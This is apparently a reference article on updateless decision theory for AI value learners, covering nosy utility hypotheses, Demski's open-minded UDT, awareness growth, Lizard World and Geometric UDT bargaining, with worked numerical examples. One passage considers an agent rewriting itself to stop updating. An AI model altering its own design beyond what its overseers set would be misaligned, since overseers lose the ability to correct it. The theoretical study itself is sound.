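| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Given payoffs of 90 and 100, an agent that initially assigns 1% probability to the puppies hypothesis will make puppies only if the evidence favors that hypothesis by a factor of more than 110. The third observation is enough when k = 0, but no amount of evidence is enough when k = 0.01.

Diffractor explained why in the thread under *Complete Class*. The agent values what happens in our world using a weighted sum of all the utility functions in its prior, where the weights reflect how much each one cares about our world. Strong evidence against a non-nosy hypothesis reduces its weight in our world almost to zero, because it cares only about worlds where it is true, and those worlds rarely produce such evidence. A nosy hypothesis keeps its weight because it cares about our world even though it is false here.

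Caring about other worlds can also give the agent more reason to learn. In the comments on *Geometric UDT*, Demski describes a nosy hypothesis as one that assigns value to the same outcomes for people whether or not it states their true values, but he adds that there are other ways to be nosy. Suppose that people in each world want those in the other to get whatever *they* value, and care about this as much as about their own world. Matching the action to the world is then worth 100 + 90 = 190 under either hypothesis, while always making rainbows is worth only 100. Nosiness causes trouble when a hypothesis assigns value to outcomes in another world that the people there don't want.

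### A fixed budget of caring

In 2018, Demski thought the damage might be limited. After talking to Appel, he found it plausible that caring behaves like probability, so that any weight a hypothesis gives to other worlds reduces the weight it gives to its own. In the derivation above, however, a nosy hypothesis gives its own world full weight and adds more for other worlds, which is why always making rainbows was worth 200 to people who value rainbows.

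Suppose instead that each hypothesis has a total weight of 1 and puts a share s on the other world and 1 − s on its own. If only the rainbow hypothesis is nosy, rainbows in puppy-world contribute 0.5 × s × 100 and puppies contribute 0.5 × 90, so the agent makes rainbows there only if s is above 90%. Without a fixed total, it makes rainbows there once k is above 0.9, when about 47% of the rainbow hypothesis's weight (0.9 out of 1.9) is on the other world. Fixing the total therefore helps considerably in this case, because it stops a hypothesis that weights the two worlds equally from taking over puppy-world.

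If both hypotheses are equally nosy, the budget no longer helps, because it also reduces the puppy hypothesis's weight in its own world. In puppy-world, rainbows now score 100s and puppies score 90(1 − s), so rainbows win once s passes 47%, the same share as before. In Demski's example, the budget would halve every number in the table and leave the order of the policies unchanged. If s is above about 53%, the agent makes puppies in rainbow-world and rainbows in puppy-world, because each hypothesis puts most of its weight on the world where it is false.

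A budget also doesn't prevent many slightly nosy hypotheses from jointly outweighing the true one. Suppose the true hypothesis is non-nosy and has a prior of 1%, and the other 99% is spread over rivals that each put 2% of their budgets on the true hypothesis's world. If the rivals all favor the same outcome there and all the payoffs are equal, their combined weight is 0.99 × 0.02 = 0.0198, nearly twice the true hypothesis's 0.01. A varied set of goals seems unlikely to favor the same outcome, but it might if that outcome is useful for many purposes.

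Demski points out another way round the budget, for a related problem about beliefs. His essay, subtitled *A Defense of Open-Minded Updatelessness*, imagines lizards in another world who reward agents for how they behave elsewhere. If utilities are bounded, lizards who reward behaviour in many worlds can arguably offer less for each one. But they might reward only agents that behave as they wish in *all* of those worlds, and then the reward for any single world need not shrink.

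A value hypothesis can also gain influence without exceeding its budget if its score depends on other possible worlds. Suppose the rainbow hypothesis gives 100 if both worlds are full of rainbows and 0 otherwise. Its maximum is no higher than that of a non-nosy rainbow hypothesis, which scores only what happens in its own world, so it stays within any budget. Against a non-nosy puppy hypothesis at even odds, always making rainbows is worth 50. Matching the action to the world is worth only 45, because making puppies in puppy-world reduces the rainbow hypothesis's score to 0, so the agent again makes rainbows in both worlds. A budget limits a hypothesis's influence only if the hypothesis scores each world separately and adds up the results.

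The designer would also have to impose a budget by rescaling, because a utility function that counts puppies wherever they are has no natural total. The range rule does this as a side effect, since each world can contribute at most half a point when a function counts two worlds equally. The budget is therefore another way of normalising utility functions, and it is sensitive to extreme outcomes, as that rule is.

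### Leaving nosy hypotheses out

Designers could avoid all this by giving nosy hypotheses a prior of zero. This would lose nothing if nosy values were irrational, which was roughly cousin_it's view in 2018. He imagined someone who is grateful to Zeus for revealing that cows have feelings, and who concludes that eating cows would be wrong even if Zeus had revealed that they have none. Zeus, unlike the fallible computer HAL, is presumably not mistaken, so the conclusion cannot rest on the chance of a mistake.

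Diffractor replied that such preferences did not seem too irrational. Suppose we could look into a mathematical universe where an agent promotes torture because the people there decided it was good. We might hope that a cosmic ray would flip the sign bit of the agent's utility function so that it prevented torture instead, and that hope is not obviously irrational. The example is persuasive, but perhaps partly because the victims presumably do not want to be tortured. It is harder to wish for such a change in a universe whose inhabitants all like rainbows and have plenty of them. So the example supports some nosy values, but it does not make it likely that people would want to impose all their preferences on other worlds.

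Even so, Diffractor advised against including nosy utility functions in the prior of an updateless value learner. Judging by that prior, the learner would consider it an improvement to partly satisfy the nosy hypotheses in our world, which would add "a bunch of extra junk" from goals that people here don't have. This practical argument holds whether or not nosy values are rational. Demski was unsure whether they were, but he agreed that a value learner should not behave this way.

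In *Geometric UDT*, Demski objects to giving nosy hypotheses a zero prior because human values may well be nosy, and an agent that has ruled this out could never discover it. He prefers to keep nosy hypotheses and have them bargain with the others.

Excluding nosy hypotheses may do only moderate harm, however. An agent without them can still learn the non-nosy version of people's goal, which favors the same actions in their own world, whereas a garden robot with no hypothesis for a vegetable bed ends up serving a different goal altogether. In Demski's second example, an agent without nosy hypotheses would match its action to the world. If people are nosy, this gives each group half of the possible score by its own standards, which is 90 out of 180 for puppy-lovers and 100 out of 200 for rainbow-lovers. With the nosy hypotheses included, rainbow-lovers get 200 and puppy-lovers get nothing.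 The loss from exclusion would be greater for people who care more about other worlds than about their own.

It is also hard to tell which hypotheses to exclude. A hypothesis that counts simulated puppies as well as real ones appears to depend only on what happens in its own world, since the simulations run on physical computers there. But if someone in puppy-world accurately simulates rainbow-world with the agent in it, the number of simulated puppies depends on what the agent does when people value rainbows. To rule out this dependence, designers would have to exclude every hypothesis that assigns value to simulated beings. Many people might regard concern for such beings as an ordinary part of their values, and it would be strange if an AI system could not learn it.

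An agent's beliefs can have the same effect as a nosy utility function, even if its own utility function is not nosy. One example was Omega, who creates or destroys real puppies after simulating rainbow-world. *A Defense of Open-Minded Updatelessness* gives a starker one. Suppose an agent's prior gives a 50% chance of ending up in Lizard World instead of on Earth. The lizards value updateful behaviour for its own sake and richly reward any agent whose policy is updateful. If that reward outweighs what the agent would gain by paying in a counterfactual mugging, UDT refuses to pay on Earth, even though the agent can see that it is on Earth.

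Demski considers limiting how strongly the prior lets one world depend on what the agent does in another. Restricting beliefs this way would parallel excluding nosy values. His imaginary critic replies that unless designers can explain why reality has the same limits, they are "simply advising people to be delusional". Demski concedes for now that reality does not rule out worlds that exceed these limits.

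## Revising the prior itself

Designers who cannot keep strange worlds out of a prior might let the agent replace the prior later. This seems to contradict what it means to be updateless. But an agent could refuse to update on its observations and still ask whether its original probabilities were the right ones to start from. Macé, Clifton and Kollin, in *Open-minded updatelessness* (2023), apply this idea to possibilities that the agent had never thought of. Demski applies it to priors that give weight to too much. (Calculations and garden examples in this section that name no source are this reference's own.)

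### Alice and the reckless driver

An agent is *unaware* of a possibility if it has not thought of it, as opposed to thinking it improbable. An AI system negotiating with another, for example, might never have conceived of the standard of fairness that the other will insist on. Thinking for longer before committing to anything would be safest, but Macé and colleagues worry that competition will push early systems to commit first. In the game of Chicken, for example, two drivers speed towards each other, and the first to throw out the steering wheel wins because the other then has to swerve.

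*Awareness growth* occurs when an agent thinks of a new possibility, a case Bayes' rule does not cover. An agent that has considered only X and Y is certain that one of them is true, so it assigns probability zero to anything else and has to write a new prior. A *closed-minded* updateless agent keeps its old prior and its plan. Its behaviour stays consistent over time, but the plan may depend on a serious omission, and it offers no guidance if the agent discovers that the planned action is impossible. An *open-minded* agent adopts the prior it now thinks it should have had at the start and follows the policy it should have committed to then.

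Macé and colleagues use an example in which Alice plays Chicken against a predictor that moves first but foresees how she will respond to each move. Alice gets 0 if the predictor swerves and she dares, −1 if the predictor dares and she swerves, and −10 if both dare. An updateful Alice who sees the predictor dare will swerve to avoid the crash, so the predictor dares. An updateless Alice commits to daring whatever she sees, so the predictor swerves.

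Some predictors, however, may be "crazy", meaning they dare Alice whatever her policy is. If p is the prior probability of a crazy predictor, her two serious options compare as follows.

| What Alice does if the predictor dares | Utility against a normal predictor | Utility against a crazy one | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dares | 0 | −10 | −10p |
| Swerves | −1 | −1 | −1 |

Swerving is better if p is above one in ten.

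Suppose that crazy predictors have never occurred to Alice. She commits to daring, expects the predictor to swerve, and instead sees it dare. She then realises that a predictor might be crazy. A closed-minded Alice dares anyway, while an open-minded Alice asks what prior she should have given to crazy predictors before the game began, and swerves if it is above one in ten. Macé and colleagues do not say how she should choose that prior. Giving every type of opponent the same probability would make it one half, which they call unrealistic. She might do better to consider how often evolution, or some similar process, would produce opponents that prefer to crash.

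Alice needs the prior probability that the predictor is crazy, not the probability after she has seen it dare. Suppose she decides that the prior should have been 5%. Daring was then worth −0.5 at the start and swerving −1, so she sticks with daring. A normal predictor would have foreseen this and swerved, so this one must be crazy, and she crashes and gets −10. Being open-minded changes only Alice's starting point, and she is still updateless about what she observes.

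### Why Alice cannot be both optimal and unexploitable

If the right prior was 20%, swerving is worth −1 and daring is worth −2, so an open-minded Alice swerves. A normal predictor can foresee this too. By daring, it makes her think of crazy predictors, and she then swerves, even though the predictor would have swerved if she had stayed closed-minded.

Macé and colleagues call an agent *exploitable* when an adversary can gain by increasing its awareness and, against that adversary, the agent's new best policy does worse than its old one. (The agent's new beliefs supply the standard for both.) They then define two kinds of open-minded agent:

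- An *ex-ante optimal* agent revises its prior each time its awareness grows. It then follows the policy that is best by the revised prior, out of those that fit what it has already done.
- An *unexploitable* agent does the same unless the change would make it exploitable. In that case it keeps to the policies it found acceptable before its awareness grew.

With a prior of 20%, Alice must swerve to be ex-ante optimal, but she must dare to be unexploitable. She cannot do both, so no rule for choosing policies can guarantee both properties in every problem. The properties are compatible in some problems. For instance, if the right prior were 5%, an ex-ante optimal agent and an unexploitable agent would both dare.

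Macé and colleagues prefer the ex-ante optimal kind because of the expected payoffs. If there is a 20% chance that the predictor is not normal, swerving leaves Alice 1 worse off when it is normal and 9 better off when it isn't, for an average gain of 1. Someone who accepts the revised prior would have to give up that gain just to deny an adversary its advantage.

One reader of the post replied that this brings back the race to commit, because agents would adopt crazy strategies so that others would notice, add those strategies to their priors, and give in. One of the authors answered that Alice would also have wanted to swerve if she had known about crazy predictors from the beginning, so being open-minded leaves her no worse off than being fully aware. The reader pointed out that anyone who gives in to threats could offer the same excuse. The author's answer seems correct about Alice, since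 she swerves because of her prior and would have had that prior anyway. But it assumes that a threat can make her aware of a possibility without also inflating the prior she assigns to it, and an agent with no settled method for choosing priors might find it hard to separate the two.

### Revising a prior over goals

Macé and colleagues leave for later work the question of whether agents should be open-minded about their values as well as about facts. The answer would change what the garden robot does. The robot had considered only a lawn (0.7) and a meadow (0.3), so it took ten notes reading "dig it over" as evidence for a meadow. If it now thinks of a vegetable bed, it might decide that this goal should have had a prior of 1%, and that an owner who wants vegetables would write such a note nine times in ten. As before, an owner who wants a lawn would write it 1% of the time, and one who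 wants a meadow 2%. After a single note, digging scores 0.0090, mowing 0.0069 and leaving the grass 0.0059, so an open-minded robot would dig.

This works well if some fixed fact determines what the owner wants. A vegetable bed is then a new possibility about that fact, much as a crazy predictor is a new possibility about Alice's opponent. Without such a fact, it is unclear by what standard the robot "should have" given the new goal any weight at the start. A neighbour might even change what the robot serves just by suggesting a goal to it. Macé and colleagues note that an open-minded agent might bind itself to be closed-minded because it fears acquiring preferences it does not currently endorse. They give two other reasons: a fixed policy may take less computation, and other agents may find it easier to predict, which makes it a more effective commitment.

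### One coin toss and endless payments

Demski's *In defense of open minded UDT* focuses more on possibilities that are in the prior from the start and never lose their influence. He first extends the counterfactual mugging so that Omega returns every week to ask for another $100, always because of the same coin toss. If the coin had landed heads, Omega would have given the agent $10,000 for every week in which the agent would have paid after tails. Demski assumes that the agent can afford the payments and discounts later ones so that the totals stay finite.

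With a discount of 1% a week, always paying is worth 100 × $4,950 = $495,000 before the toss, and never paying is worth nothing. Paying only in some weeks is worth something in between. The updateless agent therefore pays every week forever. By the hundredth week, it has given away $10,000 for the sake of a world where the coin landed heads, though it has known since the first week that the coin landed tails. Demski expects many readers to feel foolish at that point. He suggests that anyone who doesn't should replace the coin with a digit of π, so that the other outcome was never even mathematically possible.

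Several commenters were unmoved. One compared the case to a single mugging in which Omega asks for a recurring payment, and this seems right, because the later visits tell the agent nothing new about the coin. Demski conceded that the example mostly persuades people who already share the intuition. (In a version with only five visits, he has the two outcomes bargain over how often to pay.)

### Lizard World and the missing assumption

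The example of Lizard World, whose inhabitants reward updateful policies, depends less on such feelings. Decision theorists usually give the agent a prior that describes only the problem in front of it. A realistic agent would have lived for some time and worked out from evidence that it was facing Omega. The conclusion that UDT pays Omega also requires that nothing else in the agent's prior would change its policy, an assumption Demski finds implausible.

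If q is the prior probability of Lizard World and R is the reward there, an updateless agent refuses to pay Omega on Earth when

q × R > (1 − q) × $4,950

At Demski's figure of 50%, any reward above $4,950 is enough. At one in a million, the lizards have to offer about $4.95 billion, which protects the agent only if something limits what they can offer. The agent's evidence that it is on Earth does not appear in the inequality, so however much of it the agent collects, the lizards keep their influence. An updateful agent can dismiss them as soon as it looks around. (It refuses Omega too, but because of the coin and not because of the lizards.)

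Designers cannot easily solve this with a narrower prior, because an agent needs a broad one to find out what sort of world it is in. The Solomonoff distribution, a standard theoretical choice, gives some probability to every world that a computer program could generate, and more to those with shorter programs. Demski argues that such a prior gives many crazy worlds enough weight to matter.

### Learning-UDT and Eventual Learning

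Demski gives two standards by which one might say that an updateless agent learns. Let P₀ be the agent's prior, and let Pₙ be what P₀ would become if the agent updated on the first n pieces of information it receives.

*Learning-UDT*: for every n there is a time tₙ after which all the agent's decisions are those of UDT with prior Pₙ.

*Eventual Learning*: at each time t, the agent decides as UDT would with prior P_f(t), where f(t) keeps rising and has no upper limit.

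In the endlessly repeated mugging, UDT with prior P₀ pays every week, while UDT with prior P₁, which includes the news that the coin landed tails, never pays. Learning-UDT would require the agent to do what both priors recommend from some week onward, so no agent can satisfy it in this problem. It therefore restricts the prior, since P₀, P₁ and all the later distributions must eventually recommend the same actions. An agent that satisfies Learning-UDT still does what its original prior recommends, except perhaps in an early period.

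Eventual Learning allows the agent to abandon P₀. If f(t) is t/10 rounded down, the agent pays Omega for nine weeks, switches to P₁ in the tenth, and never pays again. It has lost $900, and would have received $90,000 if the coin had landed heads. Similarly, Lizard World loses its influence once P_f(t) includes enough evidence that the agent is on Earth.

The delay keeps such an agent from being simply updateful. If f(t) were equal to t, the agent would immediately use everything it knew and would never pay Omega. Demski wants slower learning, so that an agent that meets Omega every week with a *new* coin learns to pay. The agent with the tenfold delay can do this because, at each decision, it has not yet updated on that week's toss but has updated on plenty of older evidence that Omega keeps its word.

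*In defense of open minded UDT* uses Eventual Learning to show that UDT can refuse to learn in a way that seems bad, but it doesn't go as far as endorsing Eventual Learning as a requirement of rationality. Demski leaves open whether some rich prior would make ordinary UDT learn by these standards and still handle counterfactual muggings correctly.

Demski imagines a critic who objects that even an agent that updates slowly has a motive to rewrite itself to stop updating. In 2024, he answered that nobody had proved that a UDT agent would keep its own design either. That answer is weaker now, because *Understanding Trust* (2025), by Demski, Norman Hsia and Paul Rapoport, sketches basic results of this kind for several versions of UDT. Demski also answered that an agent with a broad prior might rewrite itself out of ignorance, so its wish to rewrite itself is poor evidence that doing so would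 be wise.

The alternative was to keep UDT and limit how far one world can depend on what the agent does in another. Demski compares this with assuming that the world contains no deadly traps. That assumption is probably false, but researchers may need it to study learning at all, since exploring is not rational for an agent that might do itself irreversible harm. He also suspects that a limit may arise without being imposed, because an agent with finite computing power can only believe in finitely many such dependencies at a time, though even one can be a problem if the stakes are high.

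### A known utility function and an unknown prior

Demski's most direct argument for learning the prior involves no uncertainty about values. Demski supposes people have discovered the correct human utility function and can build a working UDT agent that maximises it. They only have to choose its prior.

A very broad prior would make the agent sacrifice people's interests for the sake of worlds they don't believe in, such as Lizard World. A prior that already contained too much knowledge would make it turn down bargains that people would endorse, just as an agent that already knows how the coin landed turns down Omega's offer. So the critic suggests giving the agent exactly the prior that people have. Nobody can write that prior down, so the agent will have to estimate it by studying people. The critic decides that the agent should not be updateless about the result. The case of the two candidate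 priors, one of them disastrous by the standards of the other, bears on this question.

A numerical version shows how the wrong candidate can lead the agent to a worse choice even after it has identified the right one. Suppose candidate H gives Lizard World no probability and candidate K gives it 50%, so an agent that considers H and K equally likely gives it 25%. The lizards offer $20,000 only to agents that would refuse Omega in every case, even if H turns out to be people's real prior. Refusing is then worth 0.25 × $20,000 = $5,000, and always paying is worth 0.75 × $4,950 ≈ $3,710. The updateless agent works out that people's prior is H, which makes paying clearly better, but it still refuses. An agent that updates on the answer discards K and pays.

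This has the same structure as the nosy hypotheses problem, because K attaches a reward to what the agent does when K is false. Demski's argument would fail if candidate priors were always as separate as the answers in the envelope example, but there is little reason to expect such separation under a broad prior over priors.

Demski then applies the argument to people themselves. We don't know precisely what our own prior is, and in his view the deeper uncertainty is about which prior we would endorse on reflection. If so, we should not be fully updateless either. The critic protests that an agent has no choice but to trust its own prior, since by its own estimate no other beliefs would lead it to better decisions. Demski replies that this is true only of beliefs the agent can write out in full. A person can reasonably think that a better-informed friend has more accurate beliefs without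 knowing what they are. In symbols, A defers to B about a proposition X if

P_A(X | P_B(X) = y) = y

So if A learns that B gives X the probability y, A gives X that probability too. The critic treats what A learns about B's belief as ordinary evidence, which an updateless agent can plan for. Demski answers that the agent would need to represent every set of beliefs B might have, which may be impossible if B's beliefs are as complex as the agent's own. But he doesn't want to base his argument on limited computing power, because that would leave UDT as the ideal that real agents approximate. He mainly argues that a reason supplied by the prior is good only if the prior is good.

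Awareness growth alone would not get an agent out of Lizard World, because the agent already knew about the lizards. But Macé and colleagues also think it plausible that agents should revisit their commitments when they discover better principles for setting priors. An agent that came to see its broad prior as naive could then replace it, which is close to what Demski proposes.

### Whether updateful agents have the same trouble

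One commenter on Demski's post doubted that this problem was specific to UDT. An ordinary Bayesian might start out believing that a God who never otherwise intervenes will probably reward people after death for not eating apples. It would then avoid apples all its life. A sensible prior would give such Gods little weight, and could presumably do the same for lizards.

Demski agreed that updateful agents have a similar problem but thought UDT's was worse. An updateful agent changes the probability of a strange hypothesis with evidence, and a preference for simplicity may count against a hypothesis that needs many extra details. People can also give the agent direct feedback about the value of its options. For an updateless agent, all that matters is the hypothesis's prior weight, which neither evidence nor feedback reduces. A preference for simplicity doesn't reliably exclude lizards either,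 because they might reward behaviour in many worlds, and their description then need not single out Earth.

The apple example suggests that updateful agents have a smaller advantage than this implies. An agent would observe the same evidence whether there is no God or a God who does nothing until after death, so observation leaves the odds between them unchanged for any agent. Updateful and updateless agents differ over worlds that they can see they are not in, such as Lizard World.

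Another commenter pointed out that a broad prior would also contain opposite lizards, who punish what the first lizards reward. Strange worlds would then affect the agent's policy only if those favouring one direction had more total weight than those favouring the other. Demski admitted that he had overstated his case. He still thinks it unlikely that everything cancels, and expects that in many situations such possibilities will influence an updateless agent more than its knowledge of its own world does.

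The stakes determine how closely the two priors must match. Suppose lizards who reward updateful policies have a prior of 1.5%, lizards who reward updateless ones have 1%, and each would pay $1 million. The difference favours refusing Omega by 0.005 × $1,000,000 = $5,000. Earth has the remaining 97.5%, and paying there is worth about $4,830, so a gap of half a percentage point is enough to make the agent refuse on Earth. A designer who relied on cancellation would need some reason to expect a much closer match.

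### Choosing probabilities for new possibilities

Open-minded agents need a rule for setting the revised prior, but there is no agreed rule. Pettigrew observes in *How should your beliefs change when your awareness grows* (2022) that philosophers have a well-developed account of how to respond to new evidence but no satisfactory one for new possibilities.

The best-known proposal is *reverse Bayesianism*, due to the economists Karni and Vierø. It requires the agent to preserve the relative probabilities of the possibilities it already had. If the garden robot adds a vegetable bed with probability v, lawn and meadow become 0.7(1 − v) and 0.3(1 − v), which keeps their ratio at seven to three. The rule does not determine v. *Reverse Bayesianism and Act Independence* (Chakravarty, Kelsey and Teitelbaum, 2021) points out that this leaves the new distribution partly undetermined and adds an assumption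 to narrow it down. Alice began with only one type of predictor in mind, so the rule has no ratios to preserve, and her choice depends entirely on whether she assigns the new type a probability above one in ten.

Even the part that reverse Bayesianism does settle is disputed. In *Belief Revision for Growing Awareness*, Steele and Stefánsson (2021) argue that reverse Bayesianism is not a general requirement of rationality, and they give informal counterexamples. A new possibility can change the relative probabilities of the old ones. If it occurs to the robot that its owner might keep bees, a meadow should become more probable relative to a lawn, even though the robot has observed nothing new.

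Some authors have tried to repair the rule. Karni, Valenzuela-Stookey and Vierø (2020) generalised it to allow a discovery to rule out possibilities that the agent had taken seriously. Roussos (2024), in *Awareness revision and belief extension*, responds to counterexamples by Anna Mahtani. He argues that we need a theory of how an agent's awareness changes before we can say how its beliefs should extend to what it has become aware of.

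A more conservative option is to give some prior probability to a *catch-all*, the hypothesis that the truth is something the agent has not thought of. In *The Nature of Awareness Growth*, de Canson defends orthodox Bayesianism against the charge that it would need defective catch-all hypotheses. She holds that awareness growth is learning to draw finer distinctions. A reader of Macé and colleagues' post suggested a similar hypothesis for Alice, and a co-author agreed that a catch-all could make her more cautious about committing. But the catch-all would not determine what share of its probability she should give to crazy predictors once she had thought of them.

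An agent may also be unable to follow the instruction to work out what prior it should have had. Alice is supposed to use her improved understanding of which opponents are possible while ignoring what she has just seen this one do. One commenter questioned whether anyone can separate reasoning from observation so cleanly. An author replied that every theory that needs priors over the results of reasoning faces this difficulty. That is fair, but open-minded agents would face it each time they had a new idea.

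An ordinary Bayesian learner whose prior gives the true hypothesis some weight will, with probability 1, come to predict as well as that hypothesis does. In *On the truth-convergence of open-minded Bayesianism*, Sterkenburg and de Heide (2021) show that this guarantee can fail for learners that keep adding new hypotheses. They study a scheme by Wenmackers and Romeijn, from which Macé and colleagues took the term "open-minded".

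The trouble comes from hypotheses tailored to past data. Suppose a learner holds the correct hypothesis that a coin is fair and has seen twenty tosses. That hypothesis gave the exact sequence a probability of about one in a million. Someone now proposes a hypothesis on which that sequence was certain and the next toss will probably be heads. Even with a prior of one in a thousand, the new hypothesis is about a thousand times as probable as the correct one. Later tosses will discredit it, but then someone can propose another. Sterkenburg and de Heide prove that this can continue forever, even if the priors of all new hypotheses must come from one limited reserve of probability. In the simplest case, each gap between new hypotheses has to be only about one toss longer than the last. If new hypotheses eventually stop arriving, the guarantee holds as usual.

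They fix this by not letting old evidence count for or against a new hypothesis. The learner acts as though the new hypothesis had predicted the past exactly as well as the learner itself did, so the hypothesis starts with a probability equal to its prior. Together with the limited reserve, this restores convergence for predictions of the next observation.

Sterkenburg and de Heide study learners that predict, not agents that choose policies. But an open-minded value learner seems to face the same danger, because it gives a new goal a prior and then scores it on everything people have said so far. Anyone able to propose goals to it could tailor them to that record. The repair would make the garden robot more cautious about vegetables, since the ten notes that suggested the idea would no longer count as evidence for it. The robot would begin the eleventh week 99% sure that the goal was a meadow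 or a lawn, with a meadow far more probable. After another "dig it over", leaving the grass would score about 0.020 and digging about 0.009. After one more, the scores would be about 0.0004 and 0.008, and the robot would start to dig.

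## Bargaining between value hypotheses

Demski's latest proposal derives the weights in a revised prior from a bargain between hypotheses, instead of choosing them directly. *In defense of open minded UDT* credits the idea to Scott Garrabrant and Diffractor, admits that its own sketch is hand-wavy, and lists a sensible version as an open problem. *Geometric UDT*, published in November 2025, is Demski's attempt at a sensible version, and he also means it as an explicit model of some of the ideas of Macé and colleagues.

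Nothing inside the machine negotiates. "Bargaining" here is the name of a formula for choosing a policy. (Calculations in this section that name no source are this reference's own.)

### The Nash bargaining solution

The mathematician John Nash proposed the formula in 1950 for people who can gain by agreeing but must settle how to share the gain. It is now a common assumption in applied economics, for example in studies of wage negotiations, according to *Rational Bargaining* (2026). Each party has a fallback, which is what it gets without an agreement. Together, the fallbacks are called the *disagreement point*, or BATNA ("best alternative to a negotiated agreement"). Among the outcomes that leave nobody below their fallback, Nash's solution is the one with the largest product of the parties' gains over their fallbacks.

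Suppose Ann and Ben can share $100 if they agree on a split. If they don't, Ann gets $20 from another source and Ben gets nothing. If x is Ann's share, the product of their gains is (x − 20)(100 − x), which is largest at x = 60, where each gains $40. If a split gives Ben nothing, the product is zero, however much Ann gets.

Two properties of the solution matter for value learning. First, it needs no common scale. Doubling Ann's utility function doubles every product without changing their order, and adding a constant to it cancels when we subtract her fallback. Second, when both parties can gain, the outcome is *Pareto optimal*, meaning that no Pareto improvement on it exists.

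*unpacking geometric rationality* points out that the product is very similar to a geometric mean, which for two numbers is the square root of their product. Demski named his proposal after Garrabrant's work on geometric rationality, though he calls the connection a bit weak.

### From a prior to a policy

Geometric UDT starts by splitting the prior P into hypotheses H₁, H₂ and so on, for example one for each thing people might value. E(u | Hᵢ, π) is the expected utility of policy π if Hᵢ is true.

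The next step is to choose a disagreement policy, π_b. Demski uses the policy that an updateful agent would follow. The agent then adopts the policy with the largest product of gains over it:

π* = argmax_π Πᵢ [ E(u | Hᵢ, π) − E(u | Hᵢ, π_b) ]

He also offers a version in which the probability of each hypothesis is an exponent:

π* = argmax_π Πᵢ [ E(u | Hᵢ, π) − E(u | Hᵢ, π_b) ]^P(Hᵢ)

In an ordinary negotiation, a party's fallback is whatever it could get alone. A hypothesis cannot do anything alone, so the designer has to stipulate a fallback. Under Demski's choice, a hypothesis gains more control over the fallback as evidence for it accumulates. The choice also guarantees each hypothesis a minimum expected utility. For example, people who value puppies can expect at least as much utility as they would have got from an updateful machine.

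The guarantee is useful only if the updateful agent in the fallback cannot commit to a policy in advance. If it could, then in the nosy version of puppies and rainbows, where each hypothesis also assigns value to outcomes in the other's world, the agent would commit to rainbows everywhere before observing people, and the puppy hypothesis's guaranteed minimum would be zero.

Demski mentions two ways to specify the updateful policy. One is to maximise expected utility using the revised probabilities. When the evidence is inconclusive, the result depends on the scales of the utility functions, so using this policy as the fallback brings back the problem that Nash's formula removes. The other is *Thompson sampling*, in which the agent picks a hypothesis at random, according to its current probability, and does what is best under that hypothesis. This doesn't depend on scale, but an agent that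 assigns 3% probability to the exact opposite of what people want would pursue that opposite 3% of the time.

### Two worlds with nothing to trade

In the nosy version of puppies and rainbows, with both worlds weighted equally, the updateful policy makes the product that matches the world. This policy is worth 100 under the rainbow hypothesis and 90 under the puppy hypothesis. The table uses it as the fallback and gives each policy's gain over it.

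| Policy | Gain if people value rainbows | Gain if people value puppies | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always make puppies | −100 | +90 | −9,000 |
| Always make rainbows | +100 | −90 | −9,000 |
| Rainbows in rainbow-world, puppies in puppy-world | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Puppies in rainbow-world, rainbows in puppy-world | 0 | 0 | 0 |

As Demski intended, making rainbows everywhere is no longer the best policy. It also doesn't matter whether a world full of puppies counts for 90 or 110, though this difference was enough to make ordinary UDT switch from rainbows to puppies.

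But the learning policy only ties for the highest product, which is zero. Its reverse also has a product of zero, as does any policy that devotes the equivalent of one whole world to each good, including one that ignores the evidence and splits production evenly between the goods in both worlds. The formula therefore gives the agent no reason to prefer the policy that gives people what they want. A designer could add a rule that the agent follows the disagreement policy unless another policy has a higher product.

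The tie also depends on the exact numbers. If each hypothesis gave the other world slightly less weight than its own, the reversed policy would be worse than the matching policy under both hypotheses.

### Each world making the other's good

Trade is possible if each world is better at producing what the other's people value. Suppose the machine can make either 60 units of rainbows or 120 of puppies in rainbow-world, and either 60 units of puppies or 120 of rainbows in puppy-world. Each hypothesis values its own good equally in both worlds.

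| Policy | Rainbows in total | Puppies in total | Product of gains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each world makes what its own people value | 60 | 60 | 0 |
| Rainbows everywhere | 180 | 0 | 120 × (−60) = −7,200 |
| Puppies everywhere | 0 | 180 | (−60) × 120 = −7,200 |
| Each world makes the other's good | 120 | 120 | 60 × 60 = 3,600 |

The last policy is the best, and dividing each world's output between the two goods doesn't improve on it. The exchange here is complete, whereas Demski describes a partial one, in which a puppy-maximiser produces some rainbows in return for some puppies.

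Now suppose puppy-world is the actual world. People there want puppies, and the machine has learned this. It makes 120 units of rainbows and no puppies, in return for 120 units of puppies in a world that does not exist.

The guarantee still holds, because it concerns utility as measured under the puppy hypothesis, which includes puppies in rainbow-world. People get a good deal by their own standards if the hypothesis describes them correctly, but not if it overstates how much they care about merely possible worlds. Suppose they give the other world a weight of k, compared with 1 for their own. The exchange is then worth 120k to them and an updateful machine would have been worth 60, so they lose by the exchange whenever k is below one half. At k = 0.1, they get 12. How well the bargain protects the people who actually exist therefore depends on how accurately the agent models how nosy they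 are.

Including a non-nosy puppy hypothesis would help. If the agent cannot tell from the evidence whether the puppy-lovers are nosy, the exchange reduces the non-nosy hypothesis's score from 60 to 0, so a rule against losses excludes the exchange, however improbable that hypothesis is. The drawback is that people who really are nosy get 60 instead of 120.

### The honest prior and the fair prior

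Demski argues that an agent which chooses policies this way is still following UDT. He uses complete class theorems, which show that, under suitable conditions, any Pareto-optimal policy maximises expected utility for some prior. The bargain yields a Pareto-optimal policy, and he calls the prior for which that policy is best the *fair* prior. The *honest* prior contains the agent's actual probabilities and determines the disagreement policy. With the honest prior, an agent might completely ignore the correct value hypothesis despite overwhelming evidence.

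At even odds, ordinary UDT would also choose the exchange of goods. But if the honest prior assigns 90% to the rainbow hypothesis, making rainbows everywhere has an expected utility of 0.9 × 180 = 162, compared with 120 for the exchange, so ordinary UDT leaves the puppy hypothesis with nothing. The bargain without exponents still recommends the exchange, because the evidence is conclusive in each world and the prior therefore has no effect on the fallback.

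With exponents, the odds do make a difference. Puppy-world makes only rainbows, as before, but rainbow-world now devotes a share r of its output to rainbows. The gains are 60(1 + r) for the rainbow hypothesis and 60(1 − 2r) for the puppy hypothesis, so the agent maximises

(1 + r)^0.9 × (1 − 2r)^0.1

The maximum is at r = 0.35, which gives 141 units of rainbows and 78 of puppies across the two worlds. This split is less equal than before, but both hypotheses are still above 60.

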